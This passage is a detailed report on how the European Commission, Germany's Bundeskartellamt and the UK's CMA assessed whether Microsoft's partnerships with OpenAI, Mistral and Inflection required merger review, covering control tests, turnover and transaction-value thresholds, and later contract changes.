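# EU and German competition scrutiny of Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral

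## The two partnerships and the rules for reviewing them

Neither the European Commission nor Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened a merger review of Microsoft's partnerships with the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral AI. The Bundeskartellamt found that German law did not require notification of the OpenAI investment, and the Commission found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

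OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, and Mistral AI is a French developer of language models founded in 2023. Microsoft invested in both and supplied them with computing capacity from Azure, its cloud business, in return for rights to use or sell their models. It did not buy either company. Merger law developed around purchases of companies and is poorly suited to such deals, so much depends on exactly what the contracts gave Microsoft and when.

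### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

Microsoft and OpenAI kept many of the early terms of their partnership confidential. Much of what is public comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which examined the partnership between December 2023 and March 2025. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, Microsoft invested over $13 billion in four instalments. The CMA withheld the size of two instalments at the companies' request, but subtracting the other two from the total leaves roughly $2 billion for the pair.

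| Date | Money | Microsoft's interest | Cloud | Technology | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Share of capped profits | Azure exclusive | Access to OpenAI's technology | No right to appoint a director |
| March 2021 | Sum withheld | Share of capped profits | Azure exclusive | Closer partnership, details undisclosed | No right to appoint a director |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Share of capped profits | Azure exclusive | Contract revised, details undisclosed | No right to appoint a director |
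| October 2024 | Sum withheld | Share of capped profits | Azure exclusive | No change announced | No right to appoint a director |
| January 2025 | New Azure order from OpenAI, size undisclosed | Share of capped profits | First refusal on new capacity; API still exclusive | Exclusive licence, with exceptions | No right to appoint a director |
| October 2025 | OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | About 27% of the equity | First refusal ends; API still exclusive | Exclusive until AGI; model and product rights to 2032 | No new right announced |
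| April 2026 | Microsoft stops paying a revenue share; OpenAI's payments run to 2030 under a cap | Equity, about 25% by June 2026 | Any cloud allowed; Azure remains primary | Non-exclusive licence to 2032 | No new right announced |

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, whose investors could earn returns only up to a ceiling, and Microsoft invested in that subsidiary. The non-profit kept day-to-day management. Microsoft's formal rights in the subsidiary were mostly the protections that any large financial investor would ask for, plus one further right that the CMA redacted. After November 2023 Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on the board for some months, until it gave up the seat in July 2024.

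The commercial contracts gave Microsoft much more. It supplied all of OpenAI's computing for research, products and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. It held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including anything that counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the contract defines it. Each company also paid the other a share of its revenue from the technology. The CMA describes these rights as they stood in early 2025 and does not say when each one began. But according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, a November 2023 press release, the 2019 deal already gave Microsoft access to the technologies that OpenAI developed.

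From 2025 the two companies removed the exclusivity in stages. Microsoft (2025) announced on 21 January that it would keep only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined an order. It also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The API remained exclusive to Azure. This half of the exclusivity mattered more for competition, because rival cloud companies still could not offer their customers OpenAI's models through the API.

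Nine months later, OpenAI recapitalised, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October that it held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. The right of first refusal ended, and OpenAI committed itself to the $250 billion of Azure purchases. Microsoft's exclusive licence and the API's exclusivity would last until AGI, and an independent panel would now have to verify any OpenAI claim to have reached it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whatever the panel decided, while its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would lapse in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

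In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February, Microsoft (2026) said that neither changed the October terms. "Stateless" API calls, which keep no memory of earlier requests, would still run on Azure even when they came from the Amazon partnership. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. New products still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the change as a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells.

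Press reports of these terms do not always match what the companies have disclosed. From 2023 onwards, many reports put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49%, a figure that does not appear in Microsoft's announcements of 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 Microsoft put its stake at 32.5%, before the effect of recent funding rounds. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the 32.5% is "as converted", calculated as though every convertible claim had already become shares, and a claim on capped profits does not correspond exactly to a shareholding. GeekWire reported an investment of $13.8 billion, whereas Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives commitments of $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts the revenue share at 20% of OpenAI's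 revenue, but the companies' announcements give no percentage.

Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, nearly twice the total it has committed to invest. The contracts are at least as important to the relationship as the shareholding, and both European authorities examined the tighter, pre-2025 versions of them.

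### What Microsoft and Mistral agreed

Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership in February 2024. Microsoft invested €15 million, little more than a thousandth of its commitment to OpenAI. The investment would convert into shares only at Mistral's next funding round, at the price set in that round. Mistral also gained access to Azure's computing capacity for training and running its models, and Microsoft agreed to offer those models to Azure's customers. The OpenAI partnership also combines money, computing and distribution, and this similarity explains why regulators looked at such a small investment.

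### Merger control and antitrust rules

EU competition law offers two ways to deal with such arrangements. The first is merger control, which concerns the structure of a market. Companies notify a deal, usually before they close it, and the authority predicts whether the combination would harm competition. It can forbid the deal or accept it on conditions. The second is antitrust law, which covers companies' conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. Antitrust law requires no notification and sets no minimum level of sales, so an authority can open a case years after the companies sign an agreement. It must then prove an infringement, which takes longer than reviewing a notified merger under a deadline.

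A company that escapes merger control is still subject to antitrust rules, and in one respect is more exposed to them than if it had bought its partner outright. The law treats a parent and a subsidiary it controls as a single firm, so agreements between them do not fall under the ban on anticompetitive agreements, whereas agreements between separate firms can. The Bundeskartellamt applied this reasoning in 2023, when it said that Microsoft and OpenAI's cooperation had to comply with competition law because they did not count as affiliated companies. The CMA gave a similar warning in its own decision, noting that its lack of jurisdiction over the partnership as a merger was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

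An exclusivity clause is evidence of influence in a merger case, and in an antitrust case it may itself be the infringement if it shuts rivals out of something they need. In its merger review, the CMA weighed Microsoft's supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's technology alongside its investment and its role in OpenAI's governance, because a developer that can get computing power from only one supplier may have to follow that supplier's wishes.

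### Is there a concentration?

In a merger case, authorities consider harm to competition only after establishing that there is a concentration and that it meets a threshold.

A concentration is a lasting change in who controls or influences a company, and legal systems differ in how much influence they require. EU law requires control, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence on a lasting basis, while German law requires only a material competitive influence. The UK recognises three levels: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. Moving from a lower level to a higher one can count as a merger.

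The British, EU and German authorities all saw Microsoft as a powerful partner that stopped short of running OpenAI, and the legal label depended on where each system draws its line. Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA concluded that this influence was still "high" in 2025 but fell short of control, and it admitted that no bright line separates the two. It also relied on the recent loosening of the computing terms, so its conclusion does not settle how an authority should have assessed the older contracts. The outcome in Brussels was similar. *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission had decided against a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The Bundeskartellamt, which applies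 a lower standard, did find a concentration.

### Does it meet a threshold?

The second test keeps small deals away from the authorities. The EU Merger Regulation, the law that decides which deals the Commission may review, measures size by turnover, meaning the sales of the companies concerned in their last financial year. A concentration qualifies by either of two routes:

- The companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU.
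- The companies have combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €100 million in the EU. In addition, in each of at least three member states, their combined turnover exceeds €100 million and at least two of them each have more than €25 million.

A deal does not qualify by either route if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, because that state's authority then reviews the case. Only the Commission reviews a deal that qualifies, and the companies must notify it and wait for its approval.

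Microsoft's turnover alone is many times the worldwide threshold. The obstacle is that a second company must also have substantial European sales. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the $10 billion investment of January 2023, and its EU sales in the previous year are very unlikely to have come near €100 million. Mistral was less than a year old when it signed with Microsoft. Turnover is a useful test because it is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of a young company whose value lies in what it may sell later. Germany responded to this problem in 2017 by adding a second threshold based on the price of a deal, while the Commission turned to an older provision, Article 22 of the Merger Regulation.

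### Article 22 and the Illumina judgment

Article 22 allows a member state to ask the Commission to review a concentration that falls below the EU thresholds. The deal must affect trade between member states and threaten to affect competition significantly in the state that makes the request. Lawmakers included the provision in 1989 largely for the Netherlands, which then had no merger control of its own. For many years the Commission discouraged requests from states whose own merger law did not cover the deal. In March 2021 it began to invite such requests, particularly for purchases of promising companies in the digital and pharmaceutical sectors.

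The first big case under the new policy was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina, an American company, makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in the EU, and no member state could review the deal under its national rules. France asked the Commission to take the case anyway, several other countries joined the request, and in 2022 the Commission prohibited the merger.

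On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission had never had the power to accept a referral from a member state that has its own merger control rules if those rules do not cover the deal. The Court stressed that thresholds exist so that companies can tell in advance whether they must notify a deal, and that an open-ended referral power would defeat that purpose. If the thresholds let important deals through, it is for the legislature to change them. Member states can still refer deals that their national law covers. Some let their authorities call in deals below the ordinary thresholds, and in late 2024 the Commission accepted a referral from Italy based on such a power.

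The Commission reached its conclusions on the OpenAI and Mistral partnerships before the judgment, while it still claimed the wider power, so low turnover did not necessarily rule out a review. But Article 22 applies only to concentrations, so a member state could not refer either partnership unless it gave Microsoft control.

The judgment quickly affected another Microsoft deal. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology. Several member states asked the Commission to review the transaction but withdrew their requests after the Court ruled. On 18 September, fifteen days after the judgment, the Commission announced that it would take no decision. The Bundeskartellamt later explained that it then had to decide for itself whether to review the deal under German law.

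## Germany's 2023 finding: influence, but no duty to notify

In an unannounced 2023 review, the Bundeskartellamt examined whether Microsoft should have notified its investments in OpenAI. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision, B6-34/23, to 23 September 2023. The authority published the result on 15 November, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, so the finding does not account for that crisis or the observer seat Microsoft obtained afterwards.

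Each of Microsoft's investments up to 2023 failed at least one of the two tests, concentration and threshold, though not always the same one.

### Influence without control

Section 37 of the German Competition Act lists the transactions that count as concentrations. They include gaining control of a company and acquiring shares that bring the buyer's holding to 25% or 50% of the capital or votes, whether or not the buyer gains any real influence. The last category covers any other link that gives one company a material competitive influence over another. This allows the authority to review a smaller holding when contracts or other rights give the buyer influence comparable to that of a larger one.

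The holding can be very small. The law firm SZA's survey *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* reports that the authority treated the German Football League's purchase of about 6.5% of the sports streaming service Dyn as notifiable. The energy company E.ON gained material competitive influence over PSI, which makes control software for power grids, without buying any shares. E.ON was PSI's largest customer and had signed an investment and framework agreement with it, and the authority concluded that E.ON could shape how the software developed. But when the investment firm TPG bought a minority stake in the metering company Techem, the authority found no such influence because TPG's additional rights were too weak.

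Microsoft's investment, cloud contract and access to the technology gave it a stronger position at OpenAI than E.ON had at PSI. The Bundeskartellamt assumed that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence in 2019, or at the latest when the partnership deepened in 2021. It could leave the exact date open because the next condition was not met in either year.

### The transaction value threshold

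Germany's ordinary threshold depends on sales. The companies must have combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one of them must have more than €50 million in Germany, and another must have more than €17.5 million there. Until January 2021, the two German figures were €25 million and €5 million. A young company such as OpenAI could easily fall short of the second German figure.

Section 35(1a) of the Act provides an alternative for such cases. The worldwide figure and the first German figure still apply, but instead of the second German figure, the buyer must pay more than €400 million and the target must have substantial operations in Germany.

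Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was well above the €400 million threshold, but it did not meet the second condition because the Bundeskartellamt found that OpenAI's activities in Germany were not substantial until 2023. In July 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with no product on sale to the public, and it released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. For digital services, the authority can count monthly active users instead of sales, according to a commentary on LexBlog, a network of law firms' blogs. By that measure, OpenAI's position in Germany changed within months of ChatGPT's release.

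### Why the $10 billion did not count

By 2023, OpenAI had substantial operations in Germany, and Microsoft was paying far more than €400 million. The remaining question was whether the January investment created a new concentration. Under Section 37(2), a further transaction between companies already linked by a concentration counts as a new one only if it materially strengthens that link. The authority looked at how the contracts and economic terms had developed and concluded that it could not assume the link had deepened in a way that mattered for competition.

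The new investment was ten times the size of the first, but the test concerns influence, which does not always grow with investment. A larger claim on OpenAI's capped profits would raise Microsoft's return without giving it any more say over what OpenAI built or whom it supplied. If Microsoft already had the exclusive cloud contract and access to the technology, its influence could have stayed the same.

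OpenAI may also have become more dependent on Microsoft as its computing bills grew. The companies revised their contract in January 2023 but have not disclosed the changes, so outsiders cannot check the point that decided the outcome.

| Investment | New concentration? | Price above €400 million? | Substantial operations in Germany? | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Probably: first material influence | Yes, $1 billion | No | No |
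| March 2021 | Possibly: first influence at the latest, or a deeper link | Sum undisclosed | No | No |
| January 2023 | No: existing link not materially deeper | Yes, $10 billion | Yes, from 2023 | No |

The answers on price come from the sums the companies disclosed, and the other answers follow the authority's reasoning. No row has a "yes" in all three middle columns.

### Does investing early avoid review?

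Under German law, the duty to notify depends on the target's business when the buyer gains influence. If that influence stays at the same level, the target's later growth does not trigger a new review. If Microsoft had invested nothing in OpenAI before 2023 and then signed the same contracts for $10 billion, it would have gained influence for the first time over a company whose chatbot was spreading quickly in Germany, and it would probably have had to notify. Microsoft held the same position without a review because it had started investing in 2019.

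This does not mean that Microsoft planned to avoid a review. Investing $1 billion in a laboratory without a mass-market product was risky, and few people in 2019 would have expected a German merger authority to take an interest. The protection is also limited, because if Microsoft later gained control or reached one of the shareholding levels in Section 37, that could be a new concentration, and the authority would then assess OpenAI's German business as of that date. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said in 2023 that it would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

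There is still a good case for requiring local activity. Microsoft meets the worldwide figure and the first German figure by itself, so without the local condition it would have to notify the German authority of every purchase above €400 million anywhere in the world, even of companies with no German customers. The condition restricts German review to deals that could affect German markets.

The threshold still has some use. Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024), a law firm's commentary, puts the number of cases under it at around 130 since its introduction, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals. In 2025 the authority reviewed the purchases of CureVac and Akero, two drug developers that, according to SZA, did not yet have an approved active ingredient. The condition works least well for a company that develops its technology abroad and then reaches millions of Germans within weeks through a website.

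### Inflection: a takeover with too few German users

The same condition decided the Inflection deal of March 2024, in which Microsoft hired nearly all of the start-up's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Microsoft argued to the British authority, the CMA, that this was not a merger because the employees had resigned and signed new contracts individually, and the assets it had acquired were merely "factors of production". The CMA disagreed, but cleared the deal because it saw no significant harm to competition.

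The European Commission also considered the deal a concentration, but the companies did not meet the EU turnover thresholds. Seven member states made Article 22 requests, at the Commission's own prompting according to Noerr, but withdrew them after the Illumina judgment.

That left the national authorities. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published on 29 November, describes the hiring and the rights to Inflection's technology together as a de facto takeover. This was a change of approach. In 2019 the ticket company Eventim hired the managing director and 27 of the 45 employees of Four Artists Booking, an agency the authority had forbidden it to buy two years earlier. Mundt called the hiring annoying but said Eventim did not have to notify it.

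Microsoft had also paid more than €400 million. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany, and the authority closed the case.

The OpenAI and Inflection deals both fell outside German merger control because the law counted only the target's current activities, but they show different weaknesses in that test. Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had much German business, and OpenAI then grew. Inflection lost its staff before it could build up such a business, so the deal itself made it unlikely that Inflection would ever meet the test on its own.

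### A lower bar, and a proposed forecast

When the authority decided the OpenAI case, the leading court ruling on local activity was unfavourable to it. In November 2022 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court had ruled that Meta did not have to notify its purchase of Kustomer, an American maker of customer-service software. Kustomer processed data about people in Germany, but on behalf of its business customers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court thought that only the location of those businesses mattered, because they alone chose whether to use the software.

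Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed this in June 2025. It held in *Meta/Kustomer* that processing data about end customers in Germany can count as local activity, and that the activity must be noticeable but need not meet a high standard. The court still looked at what the target was doing at the time, not at what it might do later.

The judgment makes the 2021 row of the table less certain. OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020, and even a modest number of German customers might satisfy the lower standard. This inference is tentative because Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, considers it unclear how the standard applies outside data-processing cases. The judgment does not change the conclusion for 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to sell.

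The German government (Bundesregierung) now wants to change the statute. In its *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a bill sent to the upper house in August, it concedes that high-value takeovers relevant to competition have escaped review for lack of activity in Germany. The bill would extend the threshold to targets likely to have substantial operations in Germany, normally within two years. It would keep the €400 million figure, although Mundt had suggested lowering it to €300 million. It would also raise the ordinary sales thresholds to €750 million worldwide and to €75 million and €20 million in Germany.

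The Bundeskartellamt would have preferred the proposal to use a test of whether a deal has effects in Germany. In *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 1. Halbjahr 2026* (2026), the law firm SZA also considers that test easier to apply. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, objects in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* that the wider threshold creates new uncertainty.

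Even the new rule might not have covered Microsoft's early investments. ChatGPT appeared more than three years after the 2019 deal, well outside a two-year forecast. In March 2021 the launch was twenty months away, within that period, but an authority would have had to predict both the product and its success in Germany. A forecast works better for a company that already has a popular product and is entering one country after another than for investments made before anyone knows what the technology will become.

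### The rules that still apply

Because Microsoft and OpenAI did not count as affiliated companies, the ban on anticompetitive agreements still applied to their cooperation. Material competitive influence is enough to establish a concentration, but companies are affiliated only if one controls the other or they belong to the same group. The Azure exclusivity and the exclusive licence were obvious candidates for review under the ban, but the authority did not announce a review when it published its finding.

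The authority could also use Section 19a of the Competition Act, in force since 2021, which allows it to designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit certain practices by that company more quickly than by building an ordinary abuse case from the start. The authority had been examining Microsoft's status since March 2023, and it made the designation on 27 September 2024.

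The Bundeskartellamt's *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) bases this decision mainly on how Windows, Office, Teams and Azure fit together. It also cites Microsoft's strength in the cloud, which lets it form partnerships with AI developers such as OpenAI, sell their models on Azure and build them into its own software. The authority used the OpenAI partnership, which had escaped merger review, as one example of Microsoft's power.

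The designation lasts five years, until September 2029, and covers Microsoft as a whole. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large online "gatekeepers", applied at the time only to Windows and LinkedIn among Microsoft's products, so the German designation covers Azure and Copilot, which the EU rules did not. The designation does not find that Microsoft did anything wrong. To act against a particular practice, the authority would have to open a separate case. In the first half of 2026, SZA reports, it acted against Amazon's control of sellers' prices, partly under Section 19a, and ordered Amazon to surrender €59 million in gains.

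### Microsoft's 27% stake

Soon after the 2023 decision, a commentary on LexBlog predicted that the authority would soon return to the case, because OpenAI now had significant German business and Microsoft was likely to become more involved. The obvious occasion to do so came in October 2025, when OpenAI's recapitalisation left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company.

On its face, that is above the 25% level in Section 37. The deal would probably have met the thresholds too. OpenAI's German sales had very likely passed €17.5 million by then, in which case the ordinary threshold applied and price and local activity were irrelevant. EU law would not have taken the case away from Germany, because it does so only for deals that confer control. When OpenAI and SoftBank notified a joint venture to the Commission in April 2026, the notice recorded by Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission received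 notification of OpenAI OpCo, SoftBank Group Corp* (2026) described OpenAI's operating company as controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, not Microsoft.

Yet there is no public sign of a German notification or a second examination. The authority publishes notices of the deals it receives, such as *Laufende Fusionskontrollverfahren* (2026) on the payment company Stripe's purchase of the AI firm OpenRouter, but no such notice is known for Microsoft and OpenAI. SZA's surveys of German merger control from July 2025 to June 2026 do not mention a notification either, but they cover only selected cases, so a quick clearance could have gone unnoticed.

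Microsoft may have had good legal reasons not to notify, but neither company has explained its position, so the reasons given here are inferred. The 27% and the earlier 32.5% are both "as converted" figures, so Microsoft's actual share of the capital or votes may differ. Since both figures are above 25%, Microsoft could also argue that it had not newly reached that level. It could also rely on the 2023 reasoning. The recapitalisation ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on computing capacity, and it is hard to argue that a deal that loosens the commercial ties materially strengthens the link.

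The opposite argument is that a claim on capped profits was never a shareholding, so Microsoft first crossed the 25% line in October 2025. Ordinary shares have no profit ceiling and may carry rights that the old claim did not. If this argument is right, Microsoft bears the risk of having misjudged its duty to notify. The Bundesgerichtshof noted in the Kustomer case that the authority can fine companies that complete a notifiable deal without clearance, and can start proceedings to unwind the deal if the conditions for doing so are met.

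## The Commission's merger check on OpenAI and its look at Mistral

The Commission had to find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, whereas the Bundeskartellamt needed to find only material competitive influence. In the first half of 2024, the Commission concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but it never published its reasons. The fullest public account of the evidence is the British decision of March 2025, which applies a slightly different test.

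### What counts as control

Under Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, a buyer controls a company if it can exert lasting decisive influence over it, even if it never does. This influence can come from shares, a contract or the facts of the relationship, and the Commission considers them together.

Decisive influence usually concerns strategic decisions on the budget, the business plan, major investments and the choice of senior managers. A shareholder can have it just by being able to block such decisions. A 30% shareholder that can veto the budget can therefore have control, while a 40% shareholder may have none if somebody else owns the rest. Vetoes that only protect an investor's money, such as a veto over the company's liquidation, do not give control.

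Dependence on a supplier or lender is harder to judge. Under the Commission's 2008 guidance on jurisdiction, it can amount to control in exceptional circumstances, for example when very important long-term supply contracts coincide with structural links between the companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive supplier of computing power, under a 2023 contract that ran for about eight years, so there was a serious argument that it had control.

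### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. On the evening of 19 November Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and on 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had been on the board that dismissed him, left, and Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

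Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in less than a week. Stolton reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, personally helped to negotiate Altman's return. The choice of chief executive matters for control, and the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

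But a company in control would have known about the dismissal in advance and could have stopped it. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board during the crisis. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition, and Microsoft commented on the proposed new directors only through Altman. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events.

That conclusion is convincing as an account of those five days, but less so under the EU test, which concerns what Microsoft could do. Microsoft could credibly offer to hire OpenAI's staff partly because it already had the computing power and a licence to the technology, and it kept both after the crisis. A future board would therefore face the same threat. However, the threat works only if most of the staff want to leave, and Microsoft cannot count on that.

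Microsoft's formal rights were mostly the usual protections for an investor and gave it little say over OpenAI's strategy. The 2019 and 2021 contracts also let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, a right not listed in the table above. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 contracts did not include it.

### A check without a decision

The European Commission said in a press release of 9 January 2024, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI "might be reviewable" under the Merger Regulation. This was a preliminary step. Once companies notify a deal, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review, and it publishes the decision that ends the case. Microsoft and OpenAI did not notify a deal, so no deadline applied.

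Bloomberg reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that there would be no formal investigation. On the record, a Commission spokesperson told Stolton only that the Commission must establish a lasting change of control before it can examine harm to competition.

Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, confirmed on 28 June 2024 that the Commission had concluded after a "thorough review" that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In her speech, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, she said that the January 2023 investment and the November crisis had prompted the check. She warned that partnerships must not become a "disguise" for controlling influence. She said the Commission was ending the check but would keep monitoring the two companies.

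Three officials at DG Competition, the Commission's competition department, were more cautious in a policy brief that September. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) called the conclusion preliminary. It added that the conclusion held even after Altman's return and the grant of the observer seat, and that the department was watching the partnership closely.

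The difference in wording has little legal effect, because neither text is a decision. The European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief competition generative AI and virtual worlds* describes the brief as a staff paper that does not represent the Commission's position. But "preliminary" fairly describes a conclusion that the Commission never made binding and could revisit if the facts changed.

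The Commission has not published a reasoned decision. Vestager and the officials did not explain whether the computing contracts could have amounted to control or whether Microsoft held any veto that mattered, so rivals who disagreed had no reasoning to contest.

Even if the Commission had found that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, it would almost certainly have needed an Article 22 referral to review the deal, because OpenAI's sales were very low in 2022, the last full financial year before the crisis.

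### The British reasons

The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists a call for comments on 8 December 2023, a formal launch on 4 March 2025 and a decision the next day. Nearly all the work therefore took place before the formal inquiry began.

Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, shortly after the $10 billion investment. The CMA declined to investigate because Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 and the new contracts had not changed that. The Bundeskartellamt used much the same reasoning later that year. By the time of the 2025 decision, the CMA could no longer review the original acquisition of influence, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gone from influence to control.

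The CMA examined three sources of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. As OpenAI's largest funder, Microsoft had considerable influence over its commercial policy, whatever Microsoft's formal rights. The CMA redacted most of the examples. This influence had limits, as OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The non-profit's board also grew from four members to ten, most of them independent.

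Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI as its exclusive supplier of computing, which had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The CMA still rated this influence as high after the changes of January 2025, but accepted that the changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft.

The evidence on intellectual property was more mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Around the same time Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal. Microsoft also pointed to ChatGPT Enterprise, a product OpenAI launched in August 2023 that targeted Microsoft's business customers.

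OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The details are redacted. The companies were revising their contracts around that time, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasise its dependence and Microsoft a reason to emphasise OpenAI's freedom.

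The CMA's conclusion does not automatically hold under EU law. In the UK, de facto control means being able to determine a company's policy, and a power to veto proposals normally gives only material influence, whereas in the EU a veto over strategic decisions can be enough for control. What the CMA called a "high" level of material influence could therefore count as control under EU law if it rested on such a veto.

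The published facts suggest that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft's vetoes generally protected its investment, and OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. But the CMA redacted one of Microsoft's rights and much of its discussion of OpenAI's commercial freedom, so outsiders cannot be certain.

The case for control was stronger when the Commission reached its result, more than six months before the looser computing terms on which the CMA relied.

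### How later changes affect the arguments

| Argument for control | Main answer in 2024 | Effect of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft provided most of the money | Its votes covered only an investor's usual protections | Mixed: OpenAI has other funders, but Microsoft now holds about 25% of the equity |
| OpenAI depended on Azure | OpenAI still chose its own models and research | Much weaker: OpenAI may use any cloud, despite large Azure commitments |
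| Microsoft had an exclusive licence | OpenAI still made deals of its own, such as the one with Apple | Weaker: the licence is now non-exclusive |
| Microsoft helped Altman to return | OpenAI's staff and executives applied much of the pressure | Weaker: the board is larger and OpenAI has other suppliers |
| Microsoft had a board observer | The observer could not vote | Gone since July 2024 |

Microsoft's equity stake is the only new support for the argument that it controls OpenAI. A stake of about 25% can confer control if it carries special rights, or if the other shareholders are so scattered that its holder can usually win votes at shareholder meetings. Neither seems to apply here, since the notice of the SoftBank joint venture named the OpenAI Foundation as the controlling owner.

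The CMA put OpenAI's worldwide revenue at about $3.5 billion in 2024, so its European sales are probably well above the EU thresholds for merger notification by now. If Microsoft acquired control of OpenAI today, it would very likely have to notify the Commission first.

### Mistral: a small stake and a political dispute

The Commission was still checking the OpenAI investment when Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership in February 2024. It said it had received a copy of the agreement and would analyse it.

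Members of the European Parliament objected to the deal on political grounds. Mistral, with support from the French government, had lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, arguing that strict rules would hold back European developers. Critics such as Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, felt that talk of European champions had misled lawmakers, since Mistral then partnered with Microsoft, an American company. Merger control, however, does not assess whether a company lobbied honestly or how much Europe depends on American technology.

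Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral was very small. At a valuation of about €2 billion, it would buy 0.75% of the company. The actual stake was probably closer to 0.26%, because the June 2024 funding round that set the conversion price valued Mistral at about €5.8 billion.

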